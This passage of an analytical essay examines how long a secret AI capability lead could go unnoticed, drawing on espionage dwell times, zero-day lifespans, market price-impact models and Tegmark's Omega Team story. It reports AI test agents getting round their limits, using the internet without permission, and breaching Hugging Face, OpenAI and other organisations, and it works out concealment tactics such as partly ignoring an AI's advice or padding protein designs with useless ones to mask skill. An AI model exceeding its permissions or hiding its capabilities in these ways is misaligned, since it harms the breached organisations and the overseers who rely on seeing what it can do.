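A holder that acts often enough to build up such a record can delay detection by following the AI's advice only some of the time. Suppose again that the AI is right 95% of the time and the government alone is right half the time. If the government follows the AI on four decisions in nine and uses its own judgment on the rest, it will be right 70% of the time. This gives up more than half the gain per decision, but the rival now needs about 92 decisions to be sure instead of 15. By then the government will have made about 18 more right decisions than it would have without AI. If it had always followed the advice, it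 would have made only about 7 more by the time the rival was sure.

A government that ignores some of the AI's advice to keep its lead secret loses less if it still follows the advice on its most important decisions, though rivals may also study those decisions most closely. A naval staff that routes several convoys a week would have reason to do this, but a cabinet that makes four large decisions a year would lose more by ignoring good advice than it could gain from secrecy.

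## How long does AI-assisted cyber espionage go undetected?

Governments get some of the information an AI adviser would analyse by hacking rivals' computers, and AI can now do much of the hacking too. Rivals are more likely to notice an intrusion than to notice that a government is getting good advice, because the intruder has to act inside their networks.

The victim may find out that somebody broke in, who it was, and how capable the intruder's AI was. These discoveries can come years apart, and some never come. A government might learn of an intrusion and correctly blame a rival state without suspecting that the rival has an unusually good AI, so the rival's lead would stay hidden.

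### How long intruders stay inside

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. The usual source of dwell time figures is Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for their victims. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and one espionage tool went unnoticed for nearly 400. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise to a minority of intruders who now stay hidden for longer.

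These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found, so the true times are longer. Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In 2025, they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

A spy who stays in a network for 122 days is there for about 17 weeks, while only eleven weeks recently separated OpenAI's and Anthropic's big mathematical announcements. Someone who broke in with a secret model might therefore still be inside when a competitor had an equally good one.

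Victims also lose evidence when a spy stays undetected for a long time. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard time for keeping computer logs. By the time a victim finds a typical spy, the victim may have deleted its records of how the spy got in. Those records are the most likely to show how skilful the spy was.

### How long a software flaw stays secret

Spies sometimes break into computers through secret software flaws, called zero-days. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied about 200 of them and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). About a quarter of the working attacks built on these flaws lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or more (The Intercept, 2017).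 Flaws did not become public sooner if they were severe or in popular programs.

RAND found that after a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given stockpile of zero-day exploits. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* also quoted Brown, from Exodus, a company that supplies such exploits to law enforcement. He put their average shelf life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's data set was small and recorded when a flaw became public. An intelligence agency that found the same flaw would keep quiet, so the study can't show how often rival agencies knew of the same flaws.

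The gap between RAND's average and Brown's matters a great deal to anyone hoarding flaws. If a flaw is equally likely to expire at any time and lasts *L* years on average, the chance that it survives *t* years is

$$e^{-t/L}$$

With *L* = 6.9, a quarter of the flaws would be gone after two years and a quarter would last at least 9.6 years, close to what RAND found. The table applies the formula to a stockpile of 100 flaws. The last row is a hypothetical case in which defenders search so well that the average flaw lasts three months.

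| Average life of a flaw | Left after six months | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND) | 93 | 87 | 75 |
| 1 year (Brown) | 61 | 37 | 14 |
| 3 months (invented) | 14 | 2 | 0 |

Mandiant's more recent but narrower estimate is that attackers in 2025 began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was available. That average includes criminals who attack as many victims as they can before the patch arrives, so it is a poor guide to flaws that an agency keeps for one target.

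### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows how far apart the discoveries can be. It was built for sabotage, but outsiders have studied it more closely than almost any espionage operation. The worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made some of the centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed, change speed until they failed. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. International inspectors could see that the machines were being removed but not why, and Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway.

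By the count Axelrod and Iliev use, Stuxnet ran for 17 months before anyone noticed it. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. The plant it targeted was not connected to the internet, so its makers had built it to spread from machine to machine to get there. Each computer it infected gave someone another chance to notice it, and it kept spreading. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran and nearly all of no interest to its makers.

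Accounts differ on how Stuxnet spread so far. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that a programming error let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. The security company Symantec traced the known infections back to a handful of organisations outside the plant. If that is right, the worm was spreading outside Natanz from the start.

Specialists recognised the code's quality within weeks of obtaining it. It used four zero-days, an extraordinary number for a single program, and showed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. By the autumn most of them thought only a state could have made it and that Iran's centrifuges were the target. In June 2012 Sanger reported, citing officials, that the United States and Israel were responsible. Neither government has formally admitted it.

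Even 17 months may understate how long the malware went undetected. Somebody submitted an earlier version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody understood what it was until Symantec identified it in 2013, more than five years later.

### The AI cases, by date

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned the organisations affected. On 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity, it published the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work, targeted about thirty companies and government agencies, and got into a small number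 of them.

Anthropic knew from the beginning that an AI was involved, and which one, because the attackers were using its own service. It then had to work out who they were and whom they had attacked, which is the reverse of the usual order. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long it went undetected.

The accidental intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 has the best public timeline. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents searched other companies' computers for the test answers. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company noticed them while they were still there and shut them out two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had carried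 out the attack from beginning to end.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its network. OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's technical report gives the rest of the sequence. On 19 July a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about odd behaviour by agents on its own network. The agents had broken into OpenAI as well and read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

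OpenAI could have known sooner that its agents were misbehaving. One had tried to get round its limits on 8 May, 73 days before the company made the connection. Later that month, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the right test, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. The staff cleaned it up and restarted the tests two days later.

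OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, where it found a similar problem. The review started on 23 July and had identified three intrusions by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months even though the evidence was in its records. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Two had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reported.

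| Case | Break-in | Who noticed, and when | Public learned of it | Public learned whose AI it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign using Claude | By September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September | 13 November | 13 November |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's test agents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July | 30 July |

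In another case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and into nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified the Australian government. Meta has said that its Spark model accidentally exploited flaws in a connected service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents went beyond their limits in its own tests.

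The 2026 cases are an imperfect guide to espionage because the agents were trying to finish a test, and nobody had told them to avoid detection or keep their access for later. A spy would be more careful and would not phone the victim afterwards. Even so, these careless agents broke into two organisations that still had not noticed three months later.

### Running a model without a provider

Anthropic could stop the 2025 campaign because every request went through its computers. It has caught others in the same way, including a Russian group that targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. Detection can take time, and criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic can also only detect misuse of its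 models on its own service.

A laboratory or government that runs its own model has no outside company reading its requests. In July, only OpenAI's own staff could see what its agents were doing. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' models so that it could measure what the new model could do. When it later ran one of its monitoring systems on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI missed the intrusions for weeks even though it wanted to prevent them, and a government that had ordered such intrusions would have no reason to look for them.

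Victims now have AI too. Hugging Face first detected the attack with software that used a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then had AI agents read the log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Commercial models had refused to help because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a Chinese model that anyone can download.

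Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and repair them before anyone exploits them. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a widely used tool for storing software, and first exploited it on 26 June. OpenAI reported it to the maker on 6 July. Willison noted that a later update listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. The ten days from first use to report are far shorter than RAND's 6.9 years, but the comparison makes defenders look better than it should, because the agents were so disruptive that the software crashed, and the company whose AI found the flaw wanted it fixed.

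How long a hoarded software flaw stays usable will depend on how often two AIs find the same one. RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is for human researchers, who have different habits and interests. Copies of one model think much more alike. On 9 July two of OpenAI's agents, working separately, gained the same forbidden access to their test machine within a day. Models from different companies probably find the same flaws less often than copies of one model do, but more often than people do.

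While a hidden lead lasts, defenders' models can't find the hardest flaws in the holder's stockpile, so those flaws could be exposed only by chance. When a competitor's model catches up, defenders could find and repair many of them in the same few weeks. The flaws RAND studied expired one at a time over a decade, whereas these would last about as long as the lead. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tests showed AI's hacking abilities doubling in six months, so a stockpile that needs a two-year lead to survive is a poor investment. The flaws' short life favours using them early, and the holder can replace a lost flaw more cheaply than a human team could.

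### How far skill shows in the traces

The clearest sign of AI so far has been speed. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from a four-and-a-half-day period, according to its own timeline, quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages one every 22 seconds, day and night. Anthropic likewise noted that Claude often made several requests a second in 2025, which no human team could do.

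Investigators can tell from an attack's speed that a machine did the work, but not how capable the machine was. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was one that OpenAI had never released, but Hugging Face's announcement suggested that the intruder had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely available one. Hugging Face had carefully analysed the attacker's actions and still did not recognise that they came from a system more advanced than any on sale.

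Investigators are more likely to miss the use of a secret model when public models are good, because they can attribute an impressive attack to someone using a well-known model. In 2010, a piece of malware that used four zero-days suggested that a state was behind it. Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because a lone activist, several criminals and a state agency had each run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people.

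Many intrusions show no sign of skill. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human mistakes and badly run systems, and says that AI was not yet the direct cause of breaches. A very capable AI system that gets in through someone's careless mistake leaves much the same evidence as a mediocre hacker.

An attacker's skill would be more noticeable in the number of victims than in any one intrusion. Each victim sees only its own intrusion, while Anthropic, as the AI provider, could see about thirty at once. Without an outside provider, security companies and governments would have to compare cases to notice that one actor was active in an unusually large number of places. They would soon have cases to compare. If an intrusion is equally likely to be discovered on any day and the median time to discovery is 122 days, the median time to the first discovery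 is about 12 days for ten separate intrusions and about four days for thirty. The real times would be longer, because some intrusions are never discovered.

An agency that used its AI on a few important targets, at the pace of a human team, would probably be mistaken for a skilled intelligence service using human hackers. It would also collect little more than such a service, unless the AI could get into systems that human hackers can't. In that case, the victim's surprise would depend on how secure it had thought those systems were.

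## How much could a superior AI earn in financial markets before it showed?

Trading produces less evidence than breaking into a network, which leaves traces on the victim's computers. A trader leaves only orders, and on most exchanges the other party never learns who placed them. A laboratory that used a secret AI to trade would also have no product to launch, whereas selling the AI's inventions would put evidence in customers' hands. An AI that reads company reports and news better than anyone else can usually profit from them legally.

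The main limit on this income is price impact, the tendency of a trader's own orders to move the price against them. Buying a lot of an underpriced share raises its price, and everyone in the market can see the rise.

### Hiding among other people's orders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of a trader with secret knowledge. In the model, one trader knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, while others trade at random for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of all orders, so the random orders hide the informed ones.

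Everyone else expects the asset to be worth *p*₀. The true value *v* varies around that with variance Σ₀, so √Σ₀ is the typical size of the surprise. The random orders have a standard deviation of *σ*ᵤ shares. In equilibrium the informed trader orders *x* shares, and the market makers set the price *p* after seeing the total, *x* + *u*, where *u* is the random part:

$$x=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}\,(v-p_0)\qquad p=p_0+\frac{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}{2\sigma_u}\,(x+u)$$

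The informed trader's average profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_u\sqrt{\Sigma_0}$$

Suppose the market expects a share to be worth $100, give or take $2, and the random orders typically come to a million shares. A trader who knows the share is worth $102 buys a million shares, which pushes the price up to $101 on average. The trader gains $1 on each share, or $1 million in total. Buying more would earn less, because each extra share raises the price of all the others.

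The trade also reveals half of the trader's private information, in the sense that the variance of the asset's value halves once the market makers have seen the orders. In the example, the standard deviation falls from $2 to about $1.41.

If the trader can spread the purchase over many small orders, the profit doubles to $2 million, but by the end the price reflects everything the trader knew. Kyle shows that during the buying the price moves as randomly as it would without an informed trader. Market makers therefore see no trend in it, and although they learn what the share is worth, they don't learn who had the information or how they got it.

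If the number of random orders doubles, the trader can buy twice as much and earn twice as much without moving the price any further. The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* conclude that inside information is therefore worth more in a widely held and frequently traded share, as long as the authorities don't catch the trader.

The market makers in this model know how well informed their opponent is likely to be, but they would underestimate this if the lead were hidden. If they thought the surprises were typically $1 when they were actually $2, they would adjust the price only half as much for each order. The informed trader would then make $2 million in a single auction instead of $1 million, and the market makers, who normally break even, would lose $1.5 million. Market makers who keep losing money can start moving prices further after each order, even if they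 don't suspect an AI. The extra income from secrecy would therefore last only until they had reviewed their losses.

### What a large order does to the price

In Kyle's model, the price moves in proportion to the size of the order. Measurements of real markets give a different curve, the square-root law. If *σ* is a share's typical daily price movement, *V* is the volume that usually changes hands in a day and *Q* is the size of the order, the order moves the price by about

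$$I=c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where *c* is a constant not far from 1. With *c* = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 25% raises it by 1%.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024) ran the strongest test so far, in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*. They used records of every account trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 and treated a run of purchases or sales by one account as a single large order. Across 2,299 samples of frequently traded shares, price impact grew with order size to the power 0.489 on average. Their method gave the same figure on simulated data that followed an exact square root. The value of *c* averaged 0.84.

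They also examined 1,293 active traders individually and found an average power of 0.493. The law seems to apply to everyone, however good their strategy. The constant varied between traders, so a superior AI might trade more cheaply than most, but its costs would still rise with trade size in the same way.

An order's price impact may not depend on other traders recognising it as well informed. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another study of Tokyo data, finds that all market orders appear to move prices in the same way on average, which suggests a mechanical cause. In *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025), the square-root law held for futures on European shares across a ten-thousand-fold range of order sizes.

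Exchanges publish trading records without traders' names, but outsiders can still detect large orders in them. Traders split large orders into many small ones in the same direction, so purchases tend to follow purchases. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, used an exchange's anonymous data to reconstruct 1,012 large orders in Apple shares and found that price impact grew with order size to the power of 0.50. This is an independent researcher's study of one share, and the method sometimes mistakes several buyers for one. Correcting for that error lowers the estimate of the law's constant, which scales the price impact, from 0.69 to about 0.34.

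The law implies a best size for any trade. Suppose $1 billion of a share changes hands every day, its volatility is 2%, and an AI correctly predicts that it will soon rise by 1%. The AI buys before the rise and, for simplicity, sells afterwards at no cost. Its own buying pushes up the price, so it pays less for the first shares than for the last, and its average cost is two-thirds of the total increase its buying causes.

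| Amount bought | Share of a day's volume | Price movement caused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.2% | $87,000 |
| $40 million | 4% | 0.4% | $293,000 |
| $250 million | 25% | 1.0% | $833,000 |
| $563 million | 56% | 1.5% | $0 |

An AI could be less conspicuous by buying 4% of the day's volume instead of 25%, and it would still make about a third of the maximum profit. If it predicted a 2% rise, it could earn eight times that maximum, but only by buying as much as the whole market normally trades in a day.

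### The best fund on record

A fund making $833,000 a trade would need about 9,000 trades a year, or 36 every working day, to earn $7.5 billion. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which the firm runs mainly for its own staff, has probably made about that much in a typical recent year. Medallion averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) puts its gross returns after 2010 even higher, at 75–80%.

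Those returns apply to a fund its owners deliberately keep small. Renaissance pays out profits every year to hold Medallion at about $10 billion, according to two investing newsletters (youngandcalculated in *Quant Enthusiasts* and Faster Than Normal in *The Number That Shouldn't Exist*). Their figures are unofficial, but combined with those returns they imply a yearly profit of $6.6 billion to $8 billion.

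Renaissance's Medallion fund grew at a compound rate of 63.3% a year before fees, according to CXO Advisory's summary of a paper by the finance professor Bradford Cornell. If a $10 billion fund could keep growing at that rate, it would hold about $1.35 trillion after ten years. Renaissance's much larger funds for outside clients trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points in early 2020, Institutional Investor reported, and Cornell called their record "relatively mundane".

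Medallion may not be the upper limit. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, had net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024, according to The Week's *Why did Sebi bar US-based trading giant Jane Street from Indian market?* (2025), citing Bloomberg. But that figure is before costs, and Jane Street needed more than 2,600 people trading in 45 countries to earn it.

Medallion's profit would have covered the roughly $7 billion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. Costs have since risen steeply, and in 2025 Amazon alone spent more than $100 billion on capital equipment, much of it for data centres. The essay on secret intelligence explosions estimated that such a project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. At $7.5 billion a year, trading would take 16 months to pay for the cheapest version and 13 years for the most expensive.

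A superior AI might earn more than either firm, but nobody knows how much more. To earn $100 billion a year from trades like the one in the table, it would have to find about 480 every working day. Probably only a few hundred companies' shares worldwide trade $1 billion a day. Currencies and government bonds trade in far larger amounts, but their prices usually move less. Most of the money would have to come from other traders, and the banks and funds that lost it would want to know who was winning.

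### How quickly an edge fades

A trader's advantage shrinks fast when others learn the same thing. If *N* traders in Kyle's single auction all know the true value, each earns on average

$$\frac{\sigma_u\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}{\sqrt{N}\,(N+1)}$$

A trader who would make $1 million as the only one with a piece of information makes $471,000 if one rival also has it and about $57,000 if nine do. With many rounds of trading, profits fall further because the traders race to use the information first.

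In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found a similar decline when they simulated trading shares based on language models' judgments of whether news headlines were good or bad for a company. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility) fell from above 6 in late 2021 to a little over 1 in early 2024. They link the decline to traders' growing use of language models.

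Some of the early gains were probably not real. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested published AI strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades, and much of their advantage disappeared. The original tests used few shares and short periods. Models can also appear to predict events that were covered in their training data.

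In a live contest in late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six well-known models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Four of them lost money. Models have improved a lot since then, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. Published results probably also understate what the best private systems earn, because anyone with a strategy that still works has good reason to keep it secret.

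Anthropic's Riemann announcement came eleven weeks after OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes. If a laboratory had a lead that long, it would earn about $1.6 billion at the rate of Renaissance's Medallion fund before its rivals caught up. But it would have to trade at full scale from the first day, and Renaissance took years to build its system.

### Who can see the money

Other traders may not know who is winning, but several organisations do.

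| Observer | What it can see | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Broker or bank | The orders and positions it handles for a client | Regulators, if the trading looks suspicious |
| Exchange | Every order on its own market, and the member firm that sent it | Regulators |
| Market regulator | Orders on many markets, which it can link to account holders | Usually nobody, until it brings a case |
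| Tax authority | Yearly profits | Usually nobody, unless there is a dispute |
| Staff | The method as well as the profits | Future employers, courts and journalists |

In the United States, anyone who trades $20 million of listed shares in a day has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission as a large trader. The $40 million purchase in the table would require registration. The authorities also have an audit trail of orders in listed shares and options, and advisers to all but the smallest private funds file confidential reports.

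The public sees much less. Managers with more than $100 million in American shares must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. According to Duprey, these filings showed Renaissance's holdings of Nvidia in 2011 and Micron in 2013. The filings leave out short sales, most futures and anything the manager bought and sold between reporting dates, so they would show little of the trading by an AI that held shares for only a few hours. Anyone who buys more than 5% of a company and might seek to influence it must disclose the stake within five business days.

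A publicly listed AI lab could hardly leave billions of dollars of trading income out of its accounts, but a private lab would not normally have to publish accounts. A government could hide the income more easily, because its central bank or sovereign wealth fund already trades on a large scale and may pay no tax.

Tax disputes can also expose private firms. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee published details of option contracts that Renaissance had used to reduce its owners' tax bills. In 2021 the owners agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle the dispute. These disclosures revealed much about Medallion's finances but not how it predicts prices. Outsiders have known for decades that Renaissance has an exceptional trading system but still can't copy it.

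### A secret that came out in court

Jane Street exposed one of its own strategies through a lawsuit. In early 2024 two of its traders left for a competitor, Millennium Management, and Jane Street sued, alleging that they had taken the strategy with them. The strategy had made $1 billion in 2023, according to the trade publication Global Trading. At a hearing in April, the strategy was revealed to involve options in India. Newspapers reported this, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began an inquiry.

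According to SEBI's July 2025 order, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), Jane Street made a net profit of ₹36,502 crore, or about $4.3 billion, between January 2023 and March 2025. Almost all of it came from options on share indices. An index option is a contract whose value depends on the level of an index, such as the Bank Nifty index of 12 bank shares, on a set day.

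On the days these options expired, far more money was at stake in them than in the underlying shares. On 17 January 2024, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares, measured by exposure. SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought the bank shares and their futures to hold up the index while it built a much larger options position that would gain when the index fell. If so, Jane Street accepted the cost of moving prices in a small market to profit in a bigger one.

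| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Start of the period SEBI examined |
| April 2024 | Press reports on the lawsuit; SEBI begins its inquiry |
| November 2024 | The exchange reports to SEBI on Jane Street's trades |
| December 2024 | SEBI sets up a team to look further |
| February 2025 | The exchange sends Jane Street a caution letter |
| July 2025 | SEBI bars Jane Street from the Indian market |

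SEBI could have obtained records of all these trades, but it says it started looking because of news reports. By then the strategy had been earning money for at least 15 months, and the order came 15 months later. SEBI first linked the accounts by the email domain that Jane Street's companies had given when opening them. It used the profits to choose which days to study, but stressed that profits alone were not evidence of wrongdoing.

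Investigators disagreed even when they had the trading records. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that a review by the exchange and another by SEBI's own surveillance department in late 2024 found no proof of manipulation. The reviews covered only 16 and 17 months, respectively, of the 27 in the eventual order. Jane Street's lawyer claims that SEBI set up its new team after a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. If so, a rival helped restart the investigation.

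SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over ₹4,843 crore ($570 million) in alleged unlawful gains, about an eighth of its Indian profits, and lifted the ban after the firm put the money in escrow. Jane Street disputes SEBI's findings. On 21 October 2026 the appeal tribunal was still considering which documents the firm may see, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

### Bets that were too good

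Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, are much smaller than share markets, and a run of winning bets is easier to notice. US prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, opened a Polymarket account in December 2025 and bought 13 contracts on American action in Venezuela. He allegedly made $409,881 after US forces captured Maduro on 3 January. Prosecutors unsealed the charges on 23 April, 110 days after the capture, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal Enforcement Priorities Signal Risk To Prediction Market Users*.

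Polymarket claimed credit for identifying him, but Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* points out that the indictment credits press and social media reports of unusual trading. Either way, the bets stood out because a new account had placed large sums on one subject just before the event.

In May 2026, regulators accused a Google engineer of making about $1.2 million on Polymarket with confidential data on the year's most popular searches. He bet on at least 23 related contracts with "near-perfect accuracy", according to the complaint quoted in RotoWire's *Google Engineer Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that the company had referred dozens of its traders by August. The head of its competitor Kalshi argues that open trading records help to expose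 insiders, according to Stephanie (2026) in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*. However, he has a business interest in saying so, and nobody can count the insiders who escaped notice.

Both cases rest on a duty to keep information confidential. An AI that worked out the same answers from public evidence would not break that duty, but its bets would look just as suspicious at first, and its owner might have to explain them to an investigator. The same profit would attract far less attention in the stock market. If $1 billion of a company's stock trades each day, an AI that correctly predicted a 1% rise could make the soldier's $409,881 by buying about 6% of one day's volume.

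## Can AI-made discoveries and products pass as human work?

Traders can stay anonymous, but a discovery normally has a named author and a product has a named maker. The best-known story about a hidden AI lead, which opens the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), depends on faking both. In it, a secret group inside an AI company, the Omega Team, has a system called Prometheus that learns to improve itself in a day. Within a few years the group runs most of the world, and hardly anyone knows it exists. The story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, describes the group's disguises in enough detail to work out who would have seen through them.

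### The Omega Team's disguises

The Omegas earn their first money on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people earn small fees for tasks such as transcribing recordings. They open thousands of accounts in the names of invented people and run Prometheus's software on computers rented from Amazon. Every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars of fees, and they stop at about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

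Even $1 million a day would be too much to hide from Amazon. Shared among 5,000 accounts, it comes to $200 a day per account. Hara and colleagues (2018) found that the median worker on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour, so each account would seem to work 100 hours a day. To pass as people working eight hours a day at that rate, the Omegas would need 62,500 accounts, but in the story the whole site has only tens of thousands of workers. Customers would not notice, because each sees only a few finished tasks, but Amazon would see all the accounts, payments and rented computers.

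The Omegas then start a media company that sells animated series at 49 cents an episode. It avoids realistic human actors because people would ask who they were. The company claims to buy its films from small studios in places such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, where the Omegas hire only marketing and office staff. After three months it takes in more than $100 million a day, equal to about 200 million episodes at full price.

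In the story, commentators marvel that the characters' lips and gestures match every language, and some speculate about strong AI. The Omegas respond with spokespeople, and with real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. They also count on journalists not visiting the studios. Few would visit for a small website, but the company overtakes Netflix in two months, and newspapers would send reporters to Yakutsk to find out how. Tax inspectors there would also find studios with enormous sales and no animators on the payroll.

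Tegmark published the story when no ordinary AI could make a film. Today, viewers who doubted that people had made the series would probably suspect a commercial video generator. That suspicion would harm the Omegas less than the discovery of their secret AI.

For their last and most convincing disguise, they hire good scientists and engineers in several places and give them research reports written by Prometheus, claiming that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. The engineers test the ideas and learn to build the devices, so they have real laboratory records and can answer questions. Proxies file the patents, and companies with no visible connection launch a battery that charges in under a minute, a wire that superconducts at room temperature and a drug against most common cancers.

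An outsider who studied one of these companies would find competent people doing real work. The company's own engineers could expose the secret more easily. Scientists who receive a brilliant report want to meet whoever wrote it, and sooner or later two sites would compare notes and find that neither had written it. In the story, the world sees the technology boom but never looks for a common owner, which seems implausible given how many competition authorities and ruined companies would have to miss the possibility.

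### Checking a result without knowing its author

People can check a proof or a molecule without knowing who made it. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number. A leading journal accepted the paper within weeks, because the referees could follow the argument. An AI's owner could therefore publish through an obscure mathematician. But Zhang also had to explain his proof to experts in person, and a stand-in would have to understand it well enough to do the same.

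Laboratories can test molecules in the same way. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the designs. A laboratory needs only the protein to run such a test, so a client can leave out how it came up with the design.

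The success rate could expose the client, though. If 35% of designs work, a batch of 20 contains seven successes on average, and a designer with a 15% success rate would do that well only about 2% of the time. After several such batches, the testing laboratory would know it had an unusual client. The client could hide this by adding four useless designs for every three real ones, which lowers the success rate to 15%. Unlike the poker player, who has to lose money on purpose, the client pays only for the extra tests.

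### AI papers in peer review

An AI-written paper has already passed human review. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers, written entirely by its system, to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the company judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

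Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, submitted AI-written papers to workshops at the same conference without telling the organisers, according to TechCrunch. Reviewers accepted papers from both. The companies then announced this themselves, so the episode shows that AI-written papers can pass workshop review, but not how many others did so without being announced. The systems these companies used were much weaker than the models of late 2026.

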